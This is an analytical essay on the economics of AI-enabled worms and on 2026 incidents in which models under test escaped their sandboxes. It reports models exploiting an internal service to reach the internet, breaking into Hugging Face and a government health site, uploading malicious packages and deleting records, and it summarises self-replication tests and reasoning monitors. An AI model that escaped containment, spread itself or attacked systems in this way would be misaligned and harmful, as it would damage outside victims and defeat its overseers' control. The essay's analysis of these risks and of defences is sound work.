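OpenClaw already includes isolation, but owners have to turn it on. The researchers examined 82 configuration files published on GitHub, and none used it. Many of these owners had thought about security, since 51 of the files required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't protect against a message that arrives through a channel the agent already reads. The sample may be unrepresentative, because careful owners might keep their files private. It also included only 14 active installations, so the true share using isolation could be nearly 20 percent.

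Isolation presumably makes an agent less useful, since many owners want it to make lasting changes to their files. Other safeguards take time. One owner complained that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to an older version. At an assumed $50 an hour, that time is worth about $5,000 over a working year, probably far more than most owners would lose by unknowingly passing on a message.

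The low use of isolation is therefore better evidence that defaults matter than that owners are careless. Each owner bears the inconvenience of isolation, while much of the benefit goes to other people whose agents would otherwise catch the worm. OpenClaw's developers could turn isolation on by default and let owners opt out, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Microsoft did much the same with the Windows firewall in 2004. But young agent systems compete for users, as early operating systems did, and a strict default might send some users to a rival.

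A rival system wouldn't necessarily be safe. Hermes Agent has a scanner that blocked the original attack every time, but it missed an adapted version, which succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials.

A worm would probably spread more slowly in a real outbreak than it did in these tests. The test channels had no human readers who might notice strange requests and little other conversation to distract the agents. When agents had to retype the message, its wording became vaguer with each step, and the chain of infections averaged only three agents.

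### Models that copy themselves

An AI model might also spread by installing model files on other machines. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models in 2025 and found no credible threat of this, though the models managed many of the steps and were improving quickly. Euronews reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the research group Palisade's tests by installing an open-weight model called Qwen, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would look suspicious.

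In October 2026, Anthropic investigated whether a smaller model could spread across cheap household devices. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three of the tests.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A small model sets itself up on unfamiliar hardware | Worked on eight of nine types | Covered installation only |
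| A somewhat larger model runs across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each | Ran, producing roughly one word every three seconds | Far too slow for most uses |
| A very large model spreads software across eight simulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other | The devices had no password, and the large model ran elsewhere |

The third test came closest to a worm, but the model, GLM-5.2, didn't copy itself. It takes up more than a terabyte, and each TV box had four gigabytes of memory, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic therefore hasn't shown that any model can move by itself from one cheap device to the next.

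Anthropic extrapolated from past progress to estimate that a model with about 30 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth the size of GLM-5.2, could be capable enough by the end of 2026. Canal would have guessed the summer of 2027. Models may also learn as they spread. In another of Anthropic's tests, the success rate rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

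A capable model would still be slow on such weak hardware. Anthropic estimated that setting up a new host would take 28 to 150 hours at the speed of its TV boxes. Two million infected devices, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet had, would provide only as much computing power for AI as 40 high-end chips. An attacker could rent those chips for about $1 million a year, assuming each costs $3 an hour. The attacker would probably gain more by using the devices to flood websites or steal passwords.

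Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who co-wrote the 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that AI changes the economics of such attacks but doesn't make anything new possible. Mirai already ran on many types of device, but people had to adapt it to each one, and AI could take over that work. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to install a small program that receives commands from elsewhere, rather than copy a whole model to every device. He recommends familiar defences, such as patches, good passwords and isolating devices from one another.

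Bailey is probably right about cheap devices, where attackers have never needed much ingenuity. But lower costs can change who gets attacked, as Murphy and Stone argue. The defences are the same as those needed against Guan and colleagues' worm, but owners would need to apply more of them, and on machines they could previously neglect with little risk.

### Who can switch off a worm on household devices

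Many household devices have nobody left to supply a patch. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) reports that some manufacturers have gone out of business. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another.

Internet providers may then be the only ones able to act. Several gigabytes of model files arriving at a streaming box would be easy to notice, and a worm hiding this traffic would have to spread more slowly, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Providers would also have some time, because Anthropic expects infections to double over days. At one doubling every three days, one infected device would become two million in about two months. Quarantine worked for the Dutch provider whose customers had Mirai, but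 most of the benefit would again go to non-customers.

Schneier objects that putting the burden on device makers and internet providers excuses AI developers from responsibility. He also argues that people can always stop a runaway AI by turning the power off. That works for a data centre, including the server that ran GLM-5.2, but much less well for two million boxes in private homes whose owners don't know about the infection.

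An AI developer can cut off a worm that depends on its service. Anthropic describes a possible worm that would steal customers' login details and use a commercial AI provider's models for its reasoning. The provider could close those accounts or change how its models behave. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting instructions about rewriting the same software, and the copies used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic is best placed to train Claude not to do this. The matter is urgent because its models have already broken into real systems during tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.

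### How much damage AI might add

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from a more conventional threat, in which people use AI to write worms like WannaCry. They left out worms that rewrite themselves after release, so their figures don't cover anything like Guan and colleagues' worm.

They considered a scenario in which anyone can download an AI model that has no safeguards, and a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can use it to develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control, and works on more than 10 million systems. Few people outside governments can write one today, which is probably the main reason major worms are rare. Halstead and Righetti put the number of moderately skilled hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be at least 2,500 people.

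The risk model combines how many attackers could launch a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do, which is assumed to be $1 billion to $150 billion. In the scenario, expected damage rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm.

The estimates of attackers' abilities and intentions came from Halstead and Righetti and from a survey of security experts and forecasters with strong records, which had 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. The median expert thought the scenario would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 to 41 percent, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median forecaster thought the scenario would triple the chance, to 15 percent.

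The survey's answers about total damage are harder to believe. The median expert expected worms to cause about $15 billion of damage in 2026 even if AI did not improve, although the average since 2009 was closer to $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found this forecast implausible and gave more weight to their other estimates.

The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti warn that models have since become much better at writing exploits. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. The survey's median forecasts were that the scenario would arrive between 2029 and 2032, which now looks late. Halstead and Righetti didn't think the scenario had arrived yet, because Anthropic hadn't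 publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they couldn't rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would be enough to bring it about.

AI also helps software makers find flaws and write patches, but it does less to get people to install those patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the risk to rise for the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model is released. After that it could fall, as makers use AI to remove flaws before their software goes on sale. Giving defenders early access to a model is one way to limit this initial rise. Most respondents also thought that keeping a model's weights private and adding safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers, but they disagreed about how much.

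A safeguard that prevented a tenth of the added damage would be worth $100 million to $1 billion a year to society, but an AI developer would count only its own share of that benefit.

The table lists who could act against each threat. Nobody has measured most of the costs, so it describes them in words.

| Threat | Who could act | Cost of acting | Who suffers otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines | Owners and network administrators, by fixing many weaknesses and dividing networks | Staff time and disruption on every machine | The owners, and everyone their machines infect |
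| Worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines | The model's developer, but only before publishing the weights | Fewer users, including honest ones | Mostly people who have no dealings with the developer |
| Text that spreads between agents | The agent system's developers, by turning isolation on by default | Less convenient agents, and perhaps users lost to rivals | The agents' owners and the people they exchange messages with |
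| Worm on cheap household devices | Device makers, if they still exist | Unique passwords and years of updates on a low-priced product | Mainly the targets of attacks from the devices |
| Worm on cheap household devices | Internet providers, by quarantining customers | Support calls and annoyed customers | Mainly the targets of attacks from the devices |
| Worm that uses a commercial AI service through stolen accounts | The AI company, by closing the accounts | Monitoring, and some honest customers blocked by mistake | The account holders and the worm's victims |
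| Conventional worm that someone wrote with AI's help | AI developers, by restricting dangerous uses | Lost sales, and less help for honest security researchers | Owners of unpatched machines, their customers and their suppliers |
| Conventional worm that someone wrote with AI's help | Software makers and owners, by patching faster | Engineering, testing and downtime | Owners of unpatched machines, their customers and their suppliers |

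## Whether AI developers pay for harm to outsiders

An AI developer has some reason to make its models safer even if it never pays for an accident, because customers will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how strong this incentive is when one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, using the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

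An agency bears the whole cost of its chatbot's mistakes, through fines or a damaged reputation. The developer bears none of it but can charge more for a safer model. It decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* measures how expensive mistakes are. The developer pays for *n* units of training data and the agency for *k*, and β measures how quickly more data reduces mistakes. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own. The formula has the same shape as one that Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches.

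### Who pays for a safer model

Suppose safety work costing the developer $3 million would save each of ten agencies $500,000, or $5 million in total. If the developer can raise each agency's fee by half of what that agency saves, it collects only $2.5 million more, so it doesn't do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying $3.5 million for it, but they negotiate separately, and only after the developer has decided what to spend.

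In Tsoy's formulas, a developer that captures half of each agency's gain through a flat subscription can do less than half of the safety training that would earn the developer and the agencies the most in total. If ρ is 0.5, it does only a quarter. As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up the difference, and the chatbots end up just as safe. But each agency then pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

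The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, which doesn't raise that total. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, their combined safety training is about 53 percent above the most profitable level for the industry. But customers gain from lower prices, and when their gains are counted too, the amount of training is about 3 percent too low.

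Tsoy's results concern everyday mistakes and exclude catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that accidents cost only the firms that use the model. If the $3 million of safety work would save outsiders another $50 million, nobody in the negotiation would have a reason to count that saving.

### Firms that give AI too much access

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, adds the strangers. A firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but the firm has to give it more access to data and systems to get the benefit, so a break-in does more damage. Choi assumes that the firm's controls haven't kept up. Let θ be the AI's capability, μ the firm's readiness to use it, and λ the severity of a breach. When λθ is above 1, the firm's best amount of deployment is

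θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the best amount for society comes from replacing λ with (1 + *e*)λ.

Suppose θ is 4, μ is 3 and λ is 1. The firm would deploy 7 units of AI if breaches were impossible, but the risk of a breach leads it to deploy 4. If outsiders lose $1.25 for each dollar the firm loses, the best amount for society is 2. The firm's security budget happens to be the right size, but it is spread over twice as much AI as it should be, so the chance of a breach is 50 percent instead of 33 percent. If outsiders lose three times as much as the firm, the firm shouldn't deploy the AI at all.

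Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it, if breaches are costly enough. Losses to outsiders make cutting back desirable in more cases than the firm recognises. In the example, the firm never cuts back as AI improves, but if it counted the $1.25, it would do so with each improvement until θ reached 2.25.

Choi wrote about companies that use AI in their business. AI developers are in much the same position when they test their own models, because they let a very capable system act before they know whether their controls can contain it.

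### Tests that reached real systems

From July 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents show how developers behave when their models harm people who aren't customers, although none involved a worm.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious such incident. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software and had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Their tasks included some that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models exploited unknown flaws in an internal service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and searched for answers to their tasks. Between July 10 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data,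 and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the internal service had crashed, responders found that models had taken control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios reported these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

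Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's network led its staff to discover the connection to the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. To measure what a model can do, testers may need to turn off safeguards that block attacks, but they can monitor the test without interfering with the measurement.

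OpenAI was exposed to harm too. The models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the response forced it to stop work on an entire family of research models. Even a company that counted only its own losses would have had good reason to watch these tests. The lapse therefore resembles Microsoft's forgotten signing key more than a deliberate decision to protect customers and let outsiders bear the risk.

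Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell models, made a similar mistake between July 25 and 28, days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such incidents, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two tests. In the worst case, a model tried and failed to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

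Willison also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the messages that OpenAI's models left for one another could form the basis of a worm that spreads between personal AI agents.

### Anthropic's four cases and a shared tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found three incidents within two days, notified the affected organisations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed.

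In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machine was online. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Another model uploaded a malicious package to the Python registry, PyPI, and fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's login details to get further into its systems.

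In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, and listed ways in which they were less worrying than OpenAI's. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, concluding that its models had leaned towards believing the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and had acted recklessly. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, because the first explanation made the company look better. Microsoft had taken about six months to correct its account of the stolen signing key.

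All four cases happened in tests built by one outside company, which Anthropic identified in July as Irregular. Meta also used Irregular, and its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems after a similar error. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports a similar case at Google. Besides its own incident, OpenAI reported a test at Irregular in which a model attacked a real website.

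Four leading AI developers therefore relied on the same supplier, Irregular, to keep their models off the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that it or Irregular could have caught the error by checking the connections before the tests began. Any of the four could have paid for such a check, which would also have protected people whom the other three developers' models might harm. But each could reasonably assume that Irregular or another client had already done it, much as airport staff before the Lockerbie bombing assumed that someone in Malta had inspected the bag.

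A check like this surely costs developers less than the lost testing time, investigations and bad publicity that the incidents caused, so each firm should have made the fix out of self-interest. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that developers skip precautions because outsiders bear the loss, and what happened afterwards is more informative.

### Harm that nobody traces

The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed that anyone had broken in. Australia's government also didn't notice when, on June 18, an OpenAI model got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until September 10, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. OpenAI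 said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

A developer can therefore avoid much of its private loss by not looking for breaches or not disclosing them. Suppose a breach would cost a developer $20 million in lost business and legal fees if the public learned of it, and nothing otherwise. A precaution certain to prevent the breach would be worth $20 million to a developer that expected to be found out. If outsiders trace only one breach in ten to the developer responsible, the precaution is worth $2 million, and the developer wouldn't pay $3 million for it.

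| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later |
| OpenAI's model at the Australian Medicare site, June | The prime minister announced it two weeks after OpenAI notified the government |
| OpenAI's models at RubyGems, a registry for software in the Ruby language, May | Outside researchers published a report in September |
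| Anthropic's four cases, the earliest in January | Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found |
| Meta's model at an unnamed company | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it on August 5 |
| Google's models at three companies, May | Google confirmed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

Google had notified the three companies but decided that the public didn't need to know, because its model had stopped by itself and done no harm. According to Willison, Google had known since July. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts that month, so Google stayed silent when disclosure was already becoming normal.

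Anthropic's search is the best evidence on the other side. The company had little to fear from victims who hadn't noticed anything, yet it went on to run a broader scan of roughly 481 million records, which found no further cases as serious as the four. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to its staff and records. But Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, which followed Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face, like the other victims, had noticed nothing, Anthropic might not have begun searching until months later.

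Being found out late can harm a developer more than admitting a breach early. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly about the delay and told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. In the United States, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter questioning how Meta contained its models and who had authorised weaker safeguards during tests. If governments and reporters keep reacting this way, developers will be more likely to be exposed and will face worse consequences when they are, which will give them more reason to prevent breaches.

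The developers did bear part of the victims' costs, through help rather than payment. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and repair the damage, and reported the flaws its models had found to the software's maker. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A developer can give this kind of help only to victims it can identify.

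### What the developers gave up afterwards

OpenAI paused a form of training on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company now requires the monitoring that was missing in July whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools during training or testing. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on June 27 might well have had to stop the test.

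A pause is better evidence than an apology that a company cares about harm to outsiders, because pausing costs money and delays work. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant. But its own network had been breached, and a model that exceeds its limits is hard to sell, so OpenAI might have paused even if it cared nothing for outsiders. Microsoft's 2002 halt to Windows development was similar, since the worms had already made poor security expensive for Microsoft.

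Better-behaved models would benefit outsiders wherever the models ran. When Anthropic recreated part of the PyPI incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The drop is large, but 30 percent would still be alarming for a model with real internet access and no other safeguards. The safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

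Both companies also say that AI development should slow down when safety work falls behind. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that others can verify, and Engadget reports that OpenAI also wants a slowdown. Coordination matters because a developer that pauses alone can lose customers to its rivals.

Suppose two developers could each pause for three months. If both pause, each loses $100 million in sales but avoids $200 million of expected losses from accidents, so each is $100 million better off. A developer that pauses alone loses $600 million in sales, which leaves it $400 million worse off, while its rival gains $500 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would pause only if it valued doing the right thing at $400 million or more.

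A developer caught in this position might sincerely warn about the dangers and keep building anyway, but so might a developer that hoped its warnings would slow its rivals. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" in a post that also mentioned its upcoming Astra model. Readers can't tell from such statements which kind of developer is making them. If a company paused alone for a long time, with no breach of its own to repair, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

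### How AI developers differ from earlier software makers

In 2002, Microsoft could change the default settings on a vast number of computers, but it couldn't see what those computers did. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can do both. Anthropic could search months of its models' actions for signs of harm, which no maker of desktop software could have done after Code Red.

An AI developer can also withdraw its product. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in by July 25, whereas thousands of owners still hadn't installed Microsoft's patch when WannaCry arrived two months after its release. But on July 29, OpenAI found another version from the same family of models still running. Shutting down a model also doesn't remove what it has already left on other people's machines or stop a stolen copy from running.

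Customers probably put less pressure on AI developers over harm to outsiders. Companies hit by Code Red could move to Apache, but the victims in 2026 mostly had no say in which AI models the developers tested. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and the product they were paying for had safeguards that the test lacked. Customers do have reason to worry about a reckless model, since it might behave the same way on their own networks. That worry will push developers to make agents obey the companies that use them, but this protects outsiders less if the company using the agent is careless or is itself the attacker.

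The limit on what a firm can lose matters little for incidents as small as these, because any leading developer could pay for them many times over. It would matter if a model helped cause a worm that cost $150 billion, the top of Halstead and Righetti's range. Google and Meta could probably survive that bill, but a young company with a few hundred employees couldn't.

The biggest difference between Microsoft and leading AI developers is competition. Microsoft already dominated desktop computers when it stopped work on Windows, so it could withstand a delay of nearly two months. The AI developers have several close competitors, so they look more like the firms that raced to establish an operating system, which gained more from shipping first than from shipping safely. Competition does have one benefit, because each company's disclosure makes its rivals' silence look worse.

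Developers of open-weight models have most of the same temptations but fewer advantages. They can't search the records of a model running on someone else's computer or switch it off. If an open-weight model broke into a company, its developer would probably never know, and neither would anyone who might hold the developer responsible. The incentive Tsoy models is also weaker, because a developer that gives its model away can't charge each user more for a safer one. OpenAI expects open models to soon be as capable as its own. Delangue, whose company hosts many open models, argues that every defender needs broad access to AI. If he is right, publishing a model also gives outsiders benefits that nobody pays its developer for, and these must be weighed against the harm.

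## Why AI developers fund other people's defences

AI developers have begun spending money and computing time on fixing flaws in other people's software. The best-known programme started with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model.

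Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes Patch the Planet, a part of the company's Daybreak programme that pays outside security researchers to work with the maintainers of more than 30 open-source projects. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its security models for water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. It wants them to use the subsidies within six months. Its previous offer to water systems, made after attacks on several of them, was worth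 at most $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Google's free OSS-Fuzz service has tested important open-source programs since 2016 by feeding them malformed data. In March 2026, Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others in funding grants to help maintainers deal with the flood of AI-written reports.

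| Commitment in 2026 | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Joint grants for maintainers, March | $12.5 million | Money |
| Anthropic's donations to open-source foundations, April | $4 million | Money |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April | Up to $100 million | Credits for its own models |
| Anthropic's fund for open-source security, August | $35 million | Credits for its own models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak pledge, September | $1 billion | Subsidised access to its own models, with training and support |

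Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. At that rate, the company takes in $4 million in about half an hour and $139 million, the total of its own commitments, in about 18 hours. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, unless it could have sold the same computing time to someone else. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is much larger, equal to about 3 percent of six months' revenue for a company with Anthropic's sales.

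The sums look different from the maintainers' side. Anthropic's $4 million is about what a dozen companies together promised over three years after Heartbleed.

### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, mostly in their own software. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone has checked it, fixed it and installed the fix. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks the progress of the flaws that Anthropic itself has found in open-source software. These are the figures for November 2.

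| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Checking causes the first delay. Anthropic hires six security firms to reproduce each flaw and write a report, but they can't check flaws as fast as the models find them. The firms had confirmed more than 4,000 findings that still hadn't gone to maintainers by this route, partly for lack of staff and presumably also because some were duplicates. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once.

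In October Anthropic extended this approach with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project's maintainers what the model finds. Professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 repeated known problems or other findings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

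Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. People have searched curl for flaws for years, so it may have few serious ones left. A model can also be wrong about what a project is supposed to protect against.

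A wrong report still takes time to reject. If each of the 45 took two hours, Stenberg would spend 90 hours on them, more than two weeks of full-time work. Anthropic pays for the scan, but maintainers lose time to its mistakes, so the service has a small externality of its own. Maintainers can limit the lost time by pausing the reports or leaving the service. Anthropic recommends the scanner only to teams that already keep up with serious reports, which rules out projects like xz in 2021, when one exhausted volunteer ran it.

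Fixing flaws takes longer still. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By then it had reported 1,596 findings, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. From then until November, Anthropic sent about 150 more reports a week, while maintainers fixed about 23 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the reports were recent, some describe flaws that don't need fixing, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

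VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted even fewer fixes. It found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may account for part of the gap. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too, but even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers have fixed only 12 percent of what Anthropic reported.

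Some of the backlog isn't urgent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, which could mean that the flaws were hard to exploit or that defenders fixed them in time.

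Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix theirs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial code scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers have fixed in the whole programme. Anthropic attributes this to businesses repairing code they owned, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The main shortage is therefore paid time to work on shared components, and more scanning doesn't provide that.

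Patch the Planet is better suited to that shortage. Its researchers check reports, remove duplicates and test patches before anything reaches a maintainer. In the first five days they found hundreds of possible problems, and projects accepted dozens of patches. Its thirty projects are few compared with the 680 to which Anthropic has reported flaws.

A released fix then has to reach people's machines. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have patched it, but a company that built the library into a router must put the new version into its own update, and the router's owner must install that update. Anthropic cautions that its count of fixes doesn't measure how widely people have installed them.

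Owners also have more patches to install than before. One release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained more than five times the usual number. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance expects security teams to be overwhelmed in the near term.

Installing patches slowly has also become more dangerous. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. It finished the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. For the flaw that Blaster used in 2003, the first demonstration exploit came nine days after the patch. A programme that produces many patches can therefore leave people who are slow to install them worse off for a while.

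### The open letter of August 2026

In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined more than 100 companies in calling for stronger defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Their open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that attacks using AI will become far more common and sophisticated within months.

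The letter says AI developers should provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help, especially to critical services with small budgets. It also says they should make AI agents traceable and share what they learn about threats. The letter includes no amounts or deadlines, and no way to check whether a signatory has done its part.

The signatories ask more of others than of themselves. They want every organisation to give security the same priority as an attack in progress, above everything except critical operations, and to set higher standards for the software it buys. They ask governments to pay to defend essential services, speed up programmes that give trusted users access to capable models, and impose consequences on attackers.

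The request to buyers could matter a great deal. In 2002 the US Air Force's purchasing power helped hold Microsoft to its promises, and a hundred large companies that refused to buy insecure software would have far more of it. But the letter sets no common standard, so suppliers can't tell what they would have to do to keep these customers, and each buyer can wait for another to insist on secure software first.

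Much of the rest would increase demand for what the signatories sell. If a government funds AI tools for hospitals, some of the money will go to the companies that wrote the letter, though the hospitals might still be safer. The letter doesn't propose that developers delay a model until defenders are ready or pay for damage their models help cause, either of which would cost them more than providing access to their products. OpenAI did specify the size of its own contribution when it announced the $1 billion about a week later.

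### What the developers gain

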